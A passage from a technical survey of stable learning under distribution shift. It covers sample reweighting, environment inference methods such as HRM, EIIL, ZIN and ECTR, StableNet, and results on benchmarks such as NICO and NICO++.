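However, the year of construction was one of the 16 features in the SRDO test, so every house in the later periods lay outside the range of the training data. A linear model whose coefficient for that feature is wrong by $1,000 a year misprices a house from 2015 by about $100,000. One would expect such extrapolation to produce errors that grow with time, even if no correlation among the other features had changed. The theory of reweighting does not apply to this case, because it assumes that training and test data cover the same values.

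For the advertising test, Shen and colleagues used 56 features of users of the Chinese app WeChat to predict whether they would like an advertisement. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on five age groups. SRDO helped mainly in the groups that differed most from the training data, and the overall improvement was moderate. Shen and colleagues suggest that the features were less correlated than in the house data, which left less for the weights to correct.

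Kuang and colleagues ran a similar test in 2018 with a campaign for handbags, which drew 14,891 likes and 93,108 dislikes. DGBR matched the other methods on users in their twenties and was more accurate in the three older groups, but its errors varied more between age groups than theirs did. Kuang and colleagues attributed this to differences in the share of likes between age groups. After they resampled each group so that 13.8% of the responses were likes, DGBR was more accurate than the other methods and its errors varied less.

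The explanation is plausible, since a group with few likes is easier for any model to predict, and differences in difficulty between groups inflate the stability error. But resampling by outcome requires knowing the test users' outcomes, and it removes a kind of shift that a deployed model would face.

The Adult data set, a standard table for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, splits into ten environments by race and sex. Yu and colleagues trained on white women. The methods had similar accuracy on the other four groups of women. All of them lost accuracy on the five groups of men, but SVI lost the least. The training data contained no men, so reweighting could not balance the sexes, and any benefit must have come from its effect on correlations among the other columns, such as occupation and hours worked.

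The widest test on real data is in the 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues, which used five yes-or-no prediction tasks from US census surveys, including income, employment and public health coverage. They trained on data from Alabama or South Carolina and tested on 49 other states. Averaging improved every reweighting method on all five tasks. This supports averaging but doesn't settle whether the weights themselves helped. States also set different rules for public health coverage, as they do for food stamps, and the methods do not address that kind of shift.

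### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

In nearly all of these experiments, the people who proposed a method also chose the data, the environments and the competing methods, which were mostly linear regressions or small neural networks. None of the tests used boosted trees as a predictor, although they are a standard choice for tabular data. They would be easy to test with SRDO, because its weights do not depend on the model and common implementations of boosted trees accept sample weights.

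Other studies suggest that boosted trees would be hard to beat. XGBoost did best in Reddy and colleagues' new domains when it used all the features, and Liu and Cui found that robust optimisation did no better than tree ensembles. Neither study tested independence weights, but both show that beating least squares is weak evidence that a method would beat the models people would otherwise use.

Pretraining tabular foundation models has not removed the problem, as TabPFN-3's poor accuracy on rare groups showed. These models make the comparison even harder, because sample weights act through a training loss, and the models can predict new cases from labelled examples without minimising a loss on them. A developer could instead draw those examples at random in proportion to their weights, but with an effective sample size of 107 out of 1,000, many of the draws would repeat the same few rows.

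## Training data that mix unlabelled environments

Decorrelation does not use the fact that pooled data may come from several sources. If income predicts survival well in some hospital records and poorly in others, that difference is evidence that income is an unstable predictor. A developer who could separate the two groups of records would have the environment labels that invariance methods need.

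Distributionally robust optimisation on individual examples guards against changes in the mixture without separating the environments. Covering a hidden group with 10% of the examples takes a chi-square ball of radius 9, the same as for a mixture that puts all its weight on one of ten environments. But that ball also covers every other subset of that size, including the tenth of the data that the model predicts worst. Recovering the environments would avoid this, because the developer could then use IRM, V-REx or group DRO on a few groups.

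### How finer groups expose an unstable feature

In *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, Liu and colleagues illustrate the value of finer groups with photographs of cats and dogs. Each photograph has a background and a photographer's signature, and there are four sources:

| Source | Cats | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | in water, signed Irma | on grass, signed Eric |
| 2 | on grass, signed Eric | in water, signed Irma |
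| 3 | in water, signed Eric | on grass, signed Irma |
| 4 | on grass, signed Irma | in water, signed Eric |

Suppose the developer has two labelled data sets. In the first, 90% of the pictures come from source 1 and 10% from source 2. In the second, 90% come from source 3 and 10% from source 4. Irma signed 90% of the cat pictures in the first set and 10% in the second, so comparing the sets shows that the signature is unstable. The background looks stable in this comparison because 90% of the cats are in water in both sets. The developer would have to split each set into its two sources to see that the background's relation to the label can reverse.

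The labels that come with a data set can be too coarse, but more groups are not always better. Liu and colleagues prove that an extra environment rules out nothing if the outcome has the same relation to the currently selected features in that environment as in the others.

### Heterogeneous Risk Minimization

Finding useful groups requires knowing which features are unstable, and finding the unstable features requires useful groups. Heterogeneous Risk Minimization (HRM) alternates between the two tasks:

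1. Treat all features as unstable at first.
2. Sort the examples into K clusters that differ in how the outcome depends on the unstable features.
3. Treat the clusters as environments, and learn a predictor together with a mask that keeps only features with an invariant relation to the outcome.
4. Treat the features that the mask removes as the unstable ones, and return to step 2.

Each cluster in step 2 has a prediction model instead of a typical patient at its centre. If cluster j has a share qⱼ of the data, and hⱼ(v, y) is a normal density for the outcome y around that cluster's prediction from the unstable features v, the algorithm minimises

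−(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ hⱼ(vᵢ, yᵢ)

It then assigns example i to cluster j with a probability proportional to qⱼhⱼ(vᵢ, yᵢ). Suppose one cluster's model predicts y = v, the other's predicts y = −v, both have a standard deviation of 1, and the clusters have equal shares. An example with v = 2 and y = 1.5 belongs to the first cluster with probability 0.998. With v = 0.1 and the same y, the probability is only 0.57, because the two models make nearly the same prediction.

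In step 3, with Lₑ for the loss in cluster e and θ for the predictor's parameters, the objective is

mean of Lₑ + λ Σₖ Varₑ(∂Lₑ/∂θₖ) + α × (expected number of features kept)

The middle term is the variance of the gradients across clusters, whereas V-REx uses the variance of the losses. A predictor that is optimal in every cluster has zero gradient in each, even if some clusters are noisier. In the earlier example with unequal noise in Y, V-REx penalised the causal model, but HRM's penalty on that model is zero once the mask has removed the effect of Y.

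Liu and colleagues tested HRM on simulated data with ten features, one of which was unreliable. Of the 2,000 training examples, 95% came from an environment where that feature followed the predictable part of the outcome, and the other 5% came from one where it weakly followed the opposite of that part. The table gives errors over ten test environments.

| Method | Environment labels | Average error | Stability error | Worst-case error |
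|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 0.510 | 0.108 | 0.608 |
| Wasserstein DRO | no | 0.512 | 0.111 | 0.625 |
| IRM | yes | 0.456 | 0.015 | 0.472 |
| HRM, one round | no | 0.488 | 0.078 | 0.577 |
| HRM | no | 0.449 | 0.010 | 0.465 |

HRM did slightly better than IRM, though only IRM received environment labels, and most of HRM's gain came from repeating the loop. The two training environments differ only by covariate shift, so the distribution of the outcome given all the features is the same in both. The first clustering uses all the features, so it can separate the environments only because its linear models do not fit the true relation. Once the loop removes stable features from the clustering, the environments look much more different.

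In a second simulation, five of the ten features were effects of the outcome. ERM's error rose from 0.24 in the first training environment to 0.98 in the most distant test environment, and IRM's from 0.29 to 0.50, while HRM's stayed between 0.31 and 0.34. When only one feature was an effect of the outcome, a single round of HRM did much worse than ERM and had errors above 1 in every environment. The full loop again kept the error near 0.32. On real data about car insurance, incomes and house prices, HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. The insurance environments were partly artificial, because Liu and colleagues created them by selecting customers according to sex and outcome.

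The theory is less reassuring than these numbers. Liu and colleagues prove that the right features lead to a suitable clustering and that the right clusters lead to suitable features. They do not prove that the loop reaches either from its starting point, and the clustering step has no convergence guarantee.

### Extending the loop to images

HRM requires the stable and unstable features to be in separate columns. Pixels don't meet this requirement because one pixel can carry information about both a digit's shape and its colour. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) runs the same loop on a different representation. It describes each image by the derivatives of a network's output with respect to the network's parameters at the start of training, and compresses these derivatives into 10 to 25 components. For very wide networks, training is close to linear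 regression on the derivatives.

In this space, the algorithm finds a direction θ that predicts the outcome invariantly across clusters, and trains the network to follow it. For the next clustering, it removes that direction from each example u:

u − (u·θ) θ / ‖θ‖²

The remainder plays the part of the columns that HRM's mask removes.

On a version of Colored MNIST where a model that recognised shape perfectly would score 80%, the kernel method reached 64.8% test accuracy. ERM reached 10.6%, the original HRM 28.2%, one round of the kernel method 29.6%, and IRM with environment labels 46.8%. IRM's score is well below the 66% that other papers report on similar data. Liu and colleagues chose IRM's settings without looking at test data, whereas the paper that introduced IRM used test data to choose them.

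In a regression simulation with separate columns, the kernel method reduced average error more than the original HRM did, but improved stability less. ERM had an average error of 5.44 and a stability error of 0.204. The kernel method lowered these to 3.66 and 0.186, and the original HRM lowered them to 3.90 and 0.050.

### Splitting the data by a first model's mistakes

Another way to find groups is to examine where an ordinary model fails. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (EIIL; Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) first trains a reference model, usually by ERM, and freezes it. It then searches for the division of the data into two groups that most violates invariance for that model. It measures violation as IRM does, by multiplying all the model's outputs by a number w and computing how fast the loss in a group changes at w = 1. A large derivative means that the model is far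 too confident or not confident enough for that group. Finally, EIIL trains a new model with IRM or group DRO, using the inferred groups as environments.

Suppose the reference model for Colored MNIST uses only colour. The most extreme division puts the images whose colour matches the label in one group and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label perfectly in the first group and is always wrong in the second, while shape is right 75% of the time in both. IRM can easily detect this difference, which is larger than in the original environments, where colour was right 80% and 90% of the time. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, against 65.5% for IRM with the original environment labels.

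On Waterbirds, EIIL with group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for group DRO with true labels. It worked better with a reference model that had not finished training, probably because networks learn to use the background early in training. In classifying online comments as toxic or not, it raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. However, Creager and colleagues tuned all the methods in the comment experiment by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels.

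EIIL's weakness is its reference model. When Creager and colleagues reduced the label noise in Colored MNIST, shape became the better predictor in training, so ERM learned shape. EIIL then divided the images by whether shape matched the label, which made shape look unstable and colour reliable. With less than 10% label noise, EIIL failed on the test while ERM did well. In Liu and colleagues' first simulation, EIIL's average error was 0.507, almost the same as ERM's.

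Error-based upweighting, as in *just train twice*, uses the first model's mistakes more directly, by giving the examples it got wrong extra weight in a second round of training. A related method, *learning from failure*, trains a biased and a debiased network at the same time and, as Creager and colleagues describe it, weights each example by their relative losses. Neither method needs group labels for its training examples, but *just train twice* uses a validation set with group labels to choose the extra weight.

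The size of the upweighting factor matters. Among 1,000 pooled Colored MNIST images, a model that predicts from colour gets about 150 wrong. Multiplying the weight of those images by 850/150, or about 5.7, makes colour uninformative, while a model that predicts from shape is still right 75% of the time. A factor of 20 is too large, because colour then matches the label in only 22% of the weighted data. A model that predicts the opposite of what colour indicates would be right 78% of the time, more often than one that uses shape.

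### Two processes, one pooled distribution

EIIL's failure with low label noise is an example of a general limit. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan, Peng Cui and colleagues, 2022) proves that pooled data on features and outcomes alone cannot identify the stable features.

The example has two binary features, X₁ and X₂, and a binary outcome Y that takes each value half the time. X₁ could be a digit's shape and X₂ its colour. The data come from two environments of equal size.

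In the first process, X₁ is stable. It is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X₁ with probability 0.75 in both environments. X₂ is an effect of Y and equals it with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.9 in the other.

In the second process, X₂ is stable. It is a fair coin flip, and Y equals X₂ with probability 0.85 in both environments. X₁ is now an effect of Y and equals Y with probability 0.8 in one environment and 0.7 in the other.

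After pooling, X₁ matches Y 75% of the time and X₂ matches it 85% of the time in either process, and the two kinds of match are independent. Both processes therefore produce the same joint distribution:

| Case | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both features match Y | 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 |
| Only X₁ matches | 0.75 × 0.15 = 0.1125 |
| Only X₂ matches | 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.2125 |
| Neither matches | 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 |

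An algorithm that receives only pooled data must return the same model in both cases, however large the data set. Suppose the unstable feature matches Y only 10% of the time in the test data. Relying on X₁ then gives an accuracy of 75% if the first process generated the data and 10% if the second did. Relying on X₂ gives 10% and 85%, respectively. A model that follows the features when they agree, and picks one at random when they differ, is guaranteed at most 45% accuracy across the two tests, which is worse than guessing.

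Environment labels let the developer identify the stable feature, because its rate of agreement stays constant across environments. Lin and colleagues prove that other processes also have counterparts with the same pooled distribution but different stable features.

They also tested the methods on two versions of Colored MNIST, one for each process. The table gives test accuracy.

| Method | Environment labels | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
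|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | no | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Learning from failure | no | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| IRM | yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM did well on both. EIIL's success on the usual version came from a preference that happened to suit it.

### The assumptions that break the tie

Every method without environment labels has to add something to the pooled data:

| Method | Added assumption |
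|---|---|
| Decorrelation | Unstable features add nothing about the outcome once the stable ones are known |
| DRO on individual examples | Test distributions lie within a chosen distance of the training data |
| HRM | The outcome's relation to unstable features differs more between the hidden groups than its relation to stable ones |
| EIIL | The reference model relies mainly on unstable features |
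| Error-based upweighting | The first model's mistakes are mostly cases where an unstable feature misleads |

DRO avoids the puzzle by not trying to identify stable features.

Decorrelation's assumption is false in both of Lin and colleagues' processes, because the unstable feature is an effect of Y and helps predict it even when the stable feature is known. The probability that Y = 1 in the pooled data is

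0.06 + 0.29 X₁ + 0.60 X₂

This is exactly linear, so reweighting the data until X₁ and X₂ are independent leaves the coefficients unchanged. When the features disagree, the model predicts the label X₂ indicates. If X₂ is the unstable colour, the reweighted model is right only 10% of the time in the test, the same as a model that uses colour alone. Decorrelation therefore doesn't solve the standard Colored MNIST task, even with ideal weights and perfect measurements of shape and colour.

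When decorrelation's assumption holds and every combination of features can occur, Xu and colleagues' minimal stable set is unique, and one pooled distribution is enough to determine it. Lin and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this, because decorrelation's assumption rules out the rival processes constructed in the theorem.

### Using a recorded clue about the source

Lin and colleagues propose ZIN, a method that doesn't need environment labels but does require the developer to supply an auxiliary variable Z, such as the date or place of each record. ZIN learns a function that assigns examples to environments from Z alone. For each environment, it compares the loss of the shared classifier with that of a classifier fitted to that environment. It seeks the assignment that maximizes this gap and the features that minimize it.

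Z has to meet two conditions. Environments built from Z must add no information about the outcome once the stable features are known. For every unstable feature, there must also be some way of grouping the data by Z that makes the feature's relation to the outcome differ between groups. In hospital records, the date of admission might meet both conditions, but who pays for the treatment would fail the first if payment affects survival in ways that the other features don't capture.

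The first condition rules out using the outcome, or an arbitrary label for each example, as Z. Arbitrary labels can make any feature look unstable by putting the examples where it matches the outcome in one group and the rest in another. Lin and colleagues point out that EIIL allows this because it assigns each example separately.

In a simulation where an unstable feature became less reliable over time, ZIN used the time index and had a worst-case accuracy of 85.4%. IRM reached 85.5% with the true environments, while ERM reached 57.3%, HRM 50%, which is no better than guessing, and EIIL 16.8%. In a test on recognising smiles in CelebA portraits, where smiling correlated with gender, ZIN's worst-case accuracy was 47.6% with one auxiliary annotation, no better than ERM's, but 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0% with the gender labels.

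A bad clue can lower ZIN's accuracy. When trained to recognise land cover on other continents and tested on Africa, ZIN scored 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate, while EIIL scored 64.8% using neither. Climate partly determines what grows in a place, so it violates the first condition.

### A mixture of rules or mere noise

The same problem arises when a developer tries to measure how heterogeneous a data set is. Two hospitals may differ greatly in their patients' ages without needing different prediction rules. In *Measure the Predictive Heterogeneity*, Liu, Wu and colleagues focus on sub-populations whose prediction mechanisms differ. Their longer paper, *Predictive Heterogeneity* (2023), warns that ignoring heterogeneity harms generalisation and fairness.

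A suitable measure needs to take the model into account. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines how much information X gives about Y to someone who can use only models from a set F. Let H_F(Y | X) be the smallest expected value of −log f(Y | X) over the models f in F, and H_F(Y) the same quantity without X. The usable information is H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X). For a grouping G of the examples, one can then compute

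H_F(Y | X) − H_F(Y | X, G)

where each group has its own model. This is the gain in prediction from knowing the group.

Suppose a feature matches the outcome 90% of the time in one hospital and 10% of the time in another of the same size. In the pooled records, these opposite rules cancel out, so the feature matches half the time and looks like pure noise. Once each patient's hospital is known, the feature provides 0.53 bits of information about the outcome, out of a possible 1.

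But a search over groupings will also make real noise look like a rule. For a model that uses only colour, splitting Colored MNIST into its true environments reduces uncertainty about the label by just 0.014 bits, because colour matches the label in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, both close to the pooled 85%. Splitting the images by whether colour matches the label removes all the remaining uncertainty, 0.61 bits, and would do so even if the mismatches were random labelling errors. This second split is useless for predicting a new case, because assigning the case to a group requires knowing its label.

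Grouping the data can also improve the fit because the model is too simple. In the earlier example with Y = S², where S is −1, 0 or 1, the best straight line had a squared error of 0.22. Separate lines for S ≤ 0 and S > 0 fit perfectly, even though all the data come from one source and follow one rule. A model that includes S² would already fit perfectly, so grouping would not improve it.

So a large gain from grouping the data is evidence of different sources only if the grouping is based on something other than the outcomes it explains, such as time or place, and the gain persists with a flexible model.

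### Hiding the shift from a detector

The order in which the data were collected is one such clue, but most training programs discard it by shuffling the examples. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses this order without dividing the data into environments, which suits gradual changes with no natural boundaries, such as changing daylight in a robot's camera images. The method trains an encoder whose outputs look like independent draws from one distribution, so that a detector of distribution shifts detects none.

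The detector ranks each new encoded example against the earlier ones by its distance to its nearest neighbour. If nothing changes over time, the ranks are uniformly distributed. An imaginary bettor starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the ranks are not uniform. Without a shift, the probability that the capital ever exceeds 20 is at most 5%, so a capital above 20 is good evidence of a shift. Majumdar replaces the ranks with smooth approximations and adds the average capital to the training loss as a penalty. To detect changes in how the features relate to the label, the detector compares examples within each class.

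In a version of Colored MNIST, the colour did not match the label for 10% of images in the first half of the training sequence, 40% in the second half and 90% in the test. The method performed about as well as IRM, which was given the point where the change happened. In a robot task with 300 demonstrations, slight changes in the colours of the table and bowl during training were enough for the robot to handle very different colours later.

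On a simpler task with two numerical features, the method's accuracy varied widely with its settings. A model that doesn't use the unstable feature can reach 75% accuracy on this task, and Majumdar's main results come close. But in a sweep over settings, average test accuracy ranged from 51% to 72%, and it was 63% at the settings listed for the main experiment.

Majumdar also describes cases where hiding the shift is the wrong goal. If the training colours vary only in blue and green, an encoder can hide that variation and still be sensitive to red. The stable features also sometimes change over time. If a hospital's patients become sicker from year to year, an encoder can hide the trend only by discarding severity, which the model needs.

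### Rare conflicts within an environment

Even correctly identified environments can contain few pictures in which the background is misleading. If water accompanies 99.9% of the dogs in one environment and 90% in another, the averages in both come mostly from pictures where the background predicts the label correctly. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning Under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines invariance between environments with DRO-style weights inside each one. Its method, ECTR, uses environment labels if the developer has them and otherwise infers which environment each example belongs to from auxiliary variables, as ZIN does.

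A second network assigns the weights, which sum to 1 within each environment, so it can't shift attention from one environment to another. Let Rₑ be the weighted loss in environment e, and w a multiplier on the model's outputs, as in EIIL. The predictor minimises, and the weighting network maximises,

mean of Rₑ + λ × mean of |dRₑ/dw| − β × mean KL divergence of the weights from equal weights

with the derivative taken at w = 1. The last term keeps a few examples from dominating. The important design choice is that the same weights enter both the prediction loss and the invariance penalty.

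In three runs of a simulation with a strong, reversing correlation and noisier test features, ECTR's worst-group accuracy averaged 68.4%. When the weights affected only the prediction loss, accuracy averaged 60.5%, and the average effective sample size fell from 70% of the data to 8%. In a second series of five runs on the same configuration, ECTR's worst-environment accuracy averaged only 42%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, but its overall accuracy was higher than V-REx's in all five.

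With inferred environments, ECTR reached a worst-case accuracy of 71.2% on CelebA and 81.2% on the Adult income data, compared with 66.4% and 80.2% for the closest earlier method. Wang and colleagues then scrambled the auxiliary variables to see whether the inferred environments mattered. They mattered for house prices, where scrambling raised the mean squared error from 0.41 to 0.51, but accuracy on Adult hardly changed. The inferred memberships on Adult carried almost no information about the groups even before the scrambling, so ECTR's accuracy there cannot have come from recovering the groups.

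## Deep networks and tests on images

DWR and SRDO compute their weights from tables whose columns have fixed meanings. But the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and grass in the next, so making pixels independent of one another would not separate dogs from grass. On images, stable learning instead tries to make a network's features independent while the network is learning them.

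### Features that change during training

An image network has an extractor, which turns each image into a vector of numbers called the *representation*, and a classifier, which predicts the label from that vector. Every training step changes the extractor and therefore the features of every image. Sample weights that made the old features independent may not make the new ones independent, so the algorithm has to keep recomputing the weights.

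The representation may also fail to separate what is stable from what is not. Suppose a measures an animal's shape and b its background, each with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A network could represent them by the two features a + b and a − b. The covariance of these features is

Cov(a + b, a − b) = Var(a) − Var(b) = 0

If a and b are jointly normal, the two features are independent, so the ideal weights are all equal and the background predicts the label as well as before. Independence protects the model only if the network keeps shape and background in separate features, and the network can minimize the prediction loss without doing so.

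The number of features causes another problem. ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, which form 130,816 pairs. PACS, the collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, has fewer than 10,000 images. There are far more pairs to make independent than image weights to adjust, so reweighting can reduce the dependence between features but will not generally remove it.

### How StableNet works

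Zhang and colleagues designed StableNet in 2021 to remove nonlinear dependence at a cost that deep networks can bear. It measures dependence with *random Fourier features*, which are randomly drawn waves of the form

h(x) = √2 cos(ωx + φ)

where ω comes from a standard normal distribution and φ is uniform between 0 and 2π. If two features are independent, any function of one is uncorrelated with any function of the other. StableNet draws five waves for each feature, computes the 25 covariances between the two sets, and adds up their squares. A sum near zero suggests independence.

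In the earlier example with Y = S², S was −1, 0 or 1, and V agreed with S² in 90% of cases. DWR left the data unchanged because the covariance of S and V was already zero. But the wave with ω = 1 and φ = 0 equals 1.41 at S = 0 and 0.76 at S = ±1, and its covariance with V is −0.12. StableNet would therefore detect the dependence and adjust the weights.

Training repeats these steps for each batch of images:

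1. Pass the batch through the extractor to get its features.
2. Place them beside several stored sets of features and weights from earlier batches.
3. Adjust the weights of the current batch to reduce the total dependence over all pairs of features. The weights must be non-negative and average 1, and the stored weights stay fixed.
4. Update the extractor and the classifier to lower the weighted prediction loss.
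5. Blend the batch's features and weights into the stored sets.

The finished model needs no weights to make predictions. (As printed, the formula for the weighted covariance multiplies both waves by the weight, so their product counts it twice. Under that formula, the weights that made drug and room exactly independent for the 100 hospital patients would not score zero.)

Only the sample weights are chosen to reduce dependence between features, while the extractor and classifier minimise the weighted prediction loss. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with *disentanglement*, which forces the features themselves to be independent and so changes what they mean. In their experiments, none of the disentanglement models they trained beat an ordinary ResNet-18.

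The stored sets stand in for the full data set, which is too large to process at every step. StableNet updates each one as

new stored set = α × old stored set + (1 − α) × current batch

Each stored row is therefore a blend of many images. If the batches are independent and the extractor changes slowly, the variance of a stored feature is (1 − α)/(1 + α) times that of a single image's feature, or about 5% for α = 0.9. Blending preserves correlations, because it shrinks variances and covariances by the same factor, but it removes most nonlinear dependence, because features averaged over many images are close to normally distributed. Slow blending thus works against the purpose of the waves, although StableNet also keeps sets with smaller α, which contain mostly recent images.

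In tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding stored sets raised accuracy slightly and made it vary much less. StableNet also did better than a version that removed only linear correlation.

Other researchers have applied the same two steps, learning weights that decorrelate features and then training on the weighted examples, to other kinds of network. *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022) uses them in recommender systems that represent each user by several interests. It also describes StableGNN, which decorrelates the features of networks that take graphs as input. These networks learn their features, so they can mix stable and unstable information just as image networks can.

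### Images labelled by object and context

Testing such methods requires images whose contexts are known. *Towards Non-I.I.D. Image Classification* (He, Shen and Cui, 2019) introduced NICO, a collection of nearly 25,000 images, each labelled with an object and its context. The context can be a background, an action or an attribute. Contexts for dogs include "on grass", "on snow", "in water" and "running". NICO has 19 classes of animals and vehicles, with nine or ten contexts each.

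The context labels allow researchers to control how the training and test images differ:

- **Proportional bias.** Every context appears in both sets, but in different proportions. The *dominant ratio* compares the number of images in the most common context with the average number in the others. With ten contexts and a ratio of 5:1, the dominant context supplies 5/14, or 36%, of a class's images.
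- **Compositional bias.** Some test contexts never appear in training. A model might see dogs on grass and on snow, and then be tested on dogs in water.
- **Adversarial bias.** A context appears in training only with other classes, and in testing with the class of interest. If only cats were in water during training, a dog in water is likely to confuse the model.

He and colleagues measure the resulting shift by comparing the average features of a class's training and test images, scaled by the features' standard deviation. In experiments on subsets of ImageNet, this index had a correlation of 0.95 with a class's error rate. The index depends on the network that supplies the features, so its values can be compared only when they come from the same network.

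NICO came with CNBB, a predecessor of StableNet. CNBB pushes each feature of a small network towards −1 or 1, treats each feature in turn as the treatment, and learns balancing weights within each batch. Its gains were small. When He and colleagues trained on seven contexts at a ratio of 5:1 and tested on three others, accuracy rose from 33.7% to 35.0%. Zhang and colleagues later left CNBB out of their comparison because forcing features to two values badly harmed ResNet.

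One of He and colleagues' experiments comes close to measuring the stable learning criterion, although they report only the accuracies. They kept the dominant ratio at 5:1 in training and varied it from 1:5 to 4:1 in testing. Over the five test mixtures, CNBB was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network and slightly more even. Its accuracies average 41.7% with a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 40.4% and 2.8 points for the ordinary network. Its lowest accuracy is 39.1%, compared with the ordinary network's 37.2%.

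### StableNet's results

Zhang and colleagues tested StableNet on four image collections, including NICO. In the standard test on PACS and VLCS, they trained on three domains, such as photographs, art and cartoons, and tested on the fourth. They made the task harder by taking five times as many images from one training domain as from each of the others. On NICO, they trained on eight contexts for each class and tested on the other two. Their hardest test used MNIST-M, in which handwritten digits appear on patches of photographs. Each digit's most common background in training appeared behind a different digit in the test.

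The table gives average accuracy. On PACS and VLCS, the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test | Ordinary training | StableNet | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, training domains of similar size | 79.9% | 84.7% | 85.2% |
| VLCS, training domains of similar size | 72.5% | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| PACS, ratio 5:1:1 | 72.9% | 79.7% | 76.1% |
| VLCS, ratio 5:1:1 | 61.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
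| NICO, one dominant context per class | 51.7% | 59.8% | 57.6% |
| MNIST-M, 95% of images on the dominant background | 66.1% | 75.5% | 71.4% |

StableNet improved on ordinary training in every row. On MNIST-M its lead was only 0.4 points when the backgrounds were random, but more than nine points at 95%. The lead should grow this way if reweighting works by weakening a misleading correlation.

These averages are a poor measure of stability. In the standard test, researchers train a separate model for each held-out domain, so differences in accuracy between domains do not measure how much one model's accuracy varies. Zhang and colleagues make a similar criticism of this design. In another set of experiments on PACS and VLCS, they held out a different domain for each class, so one model was tested on several domains. They report its accuracy in each domain but no measure of spread. The standard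 deviations below are calculated from those accuracies, in percentage points.

| Data and ratio | Ordinary training: spread / lowest | StableNet: spread / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| PACS, 3:1:1 | 30.6 / 28.5% | 27.4 / 38.2% |
| PACS, 2:1:1 | 27.5 / 21.0% | 28.8 / 29.6% |
| VLCS, 3:1:1 | 20.7 / 63.4% | 18.2 / 67.5% |
| VLCS, 2:1:1 | 9.2 / 23.8% | 7.1 / 42.9% |

StableNet was more accurate in every test domain, so its lowest accuracy rose in all four cases. The spread fell in three of them, but by much less than the lowest accuracy rose. Most of the remaining spread may not come from the change of domain, because each domain contained different classes and some classes are harder to recognise.

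### NICO++ and a direct measure of spread

*NICO++* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2022), a later benchmark from the same group, reports the standard deviation of accuracy across test domains as well as the average. It expanded the collection to 80 classes and about 232,000 images. Ten contexts are common to all the classes, and each class has ten more of its own. Researchers can therefore train a model once on six common contexts and test it on the other four.

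The next table shows two such splits. The test domains in Split 1 differ in several ways, while those in Split 2 all concern season or light. JiGen also trains the network to solve jigsaw puzzles made from the images. The *ensemble of averages* combines several networks. The last row shows networks trained on images from the test domains. The stability errors follow the 2018 formula, which divides by one less than the number of domains. The published values are about 13% lower because their formula divides by the full number.

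| Method | Split 1: average / stability / lowest | Split 2: average / stability / lowest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.6 / 3.5 / 73.3 | 79.1 / 1.9 / 77.2 |
| StableNet | 78.8 / 2.5 / 76.2 | 80.1 / 2.6 / 77.5 |
| JiGen | 79.2 / 2.3 / 76.5 | 79.6 / 1.5 / 78.1 |
| Ensemble of averages | 79.4 / 3.3 / 75.0 | 80.7 / 1.7 / 79.1 |
| Group DRO | 77.7 / 3.5 / 73.4 | 79.1 / 1.8 / 77.2 |
| IRM | 68.4 / 4.5 / 61.8 | 70.3 / 2.5 / 67.3 |
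| Trained on the test domains | 85.5 / 1.2 / 84.4 | 86.3 / 1.8 / 84.3 |

StableNet's accuracy varied less across domains than ordinary training's on Split 1 and more on Split 2, though it was at least as accurate in every domain. Its largest gain on Split 1, 2.9 points, came in the outdoor domain, where ordinary training did worst. Its largest gain on Split 2, 2.7 points, came in winter scenes, where ordinary training was already fairly accurate. Improving accuracy in an easy domain raises the stability error, even if accuracy doesn't fall in any other domain.

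Regret, the shortfall from networks trained on the test domains, gives a fairer comparison. StableNet lowered the standard deviation of regret from 2.4 points to 1.4 on Split 1 and left it at 1.1 on Split 2. But JiGen, which does not try to make features independent, did better than StableNet on all three measures on Split 1. These comparisons of spread are also very uncertain because each split has only four test domains.

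NICO++ also varies the contexts by class. In one version, a context that dominates one class in training can appear with another class in the test, so the context can mislead the model. StableNet had the best result in this version, 77.4%, compared with 74.2% for ordinary training. Another version prevents such a correlation for the dominant contexts. There, StableNet's lead over ordinary training shrank to 0.2 points (78.2% versus 78.0%), and the ensemble of averages reached 79.6%. As with MNIST-M, StableNet's benefit depends on the training data containing a misleading correlation.

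Zhang and colleagues argue that NICO++ is a better benchmark because its domains differ greatly in their images but little in how images relate to labels. They estimate the second difference, concept shift, by training one network on each side of the split and measuring how often each network's predictions differ from the labels on the other side. This also counts ordinary failures to generalise, as when a network trained on photographs misclassifies a sketch of a horse that any person would recognise. For PACS, their estimates imply that a model that fits the training data perfectly must have a test error of at least 0.54 − 0.33 = 0.21, but StableNet's average error in the standard PACS test was 0.15. Although the two tests divided the styles differently, it seems likely that much of the estimated concept shift in PACS comes from the networks' failures to generalise.

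### Why sample weights can lose their effect

The main objection to reweighting deep networks is that a large network can often fit every training example. Weights matter in a small model because it has to make errors somewhere and the weights determine where, but this trade-off disappears once a network fits every example.

For a classifier with two classes, let m be the *margin*, the score in favour of the correct label. When m is large, the usual logistic loss is approximately e^(−m). Multiplying it by a weight w gives

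w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

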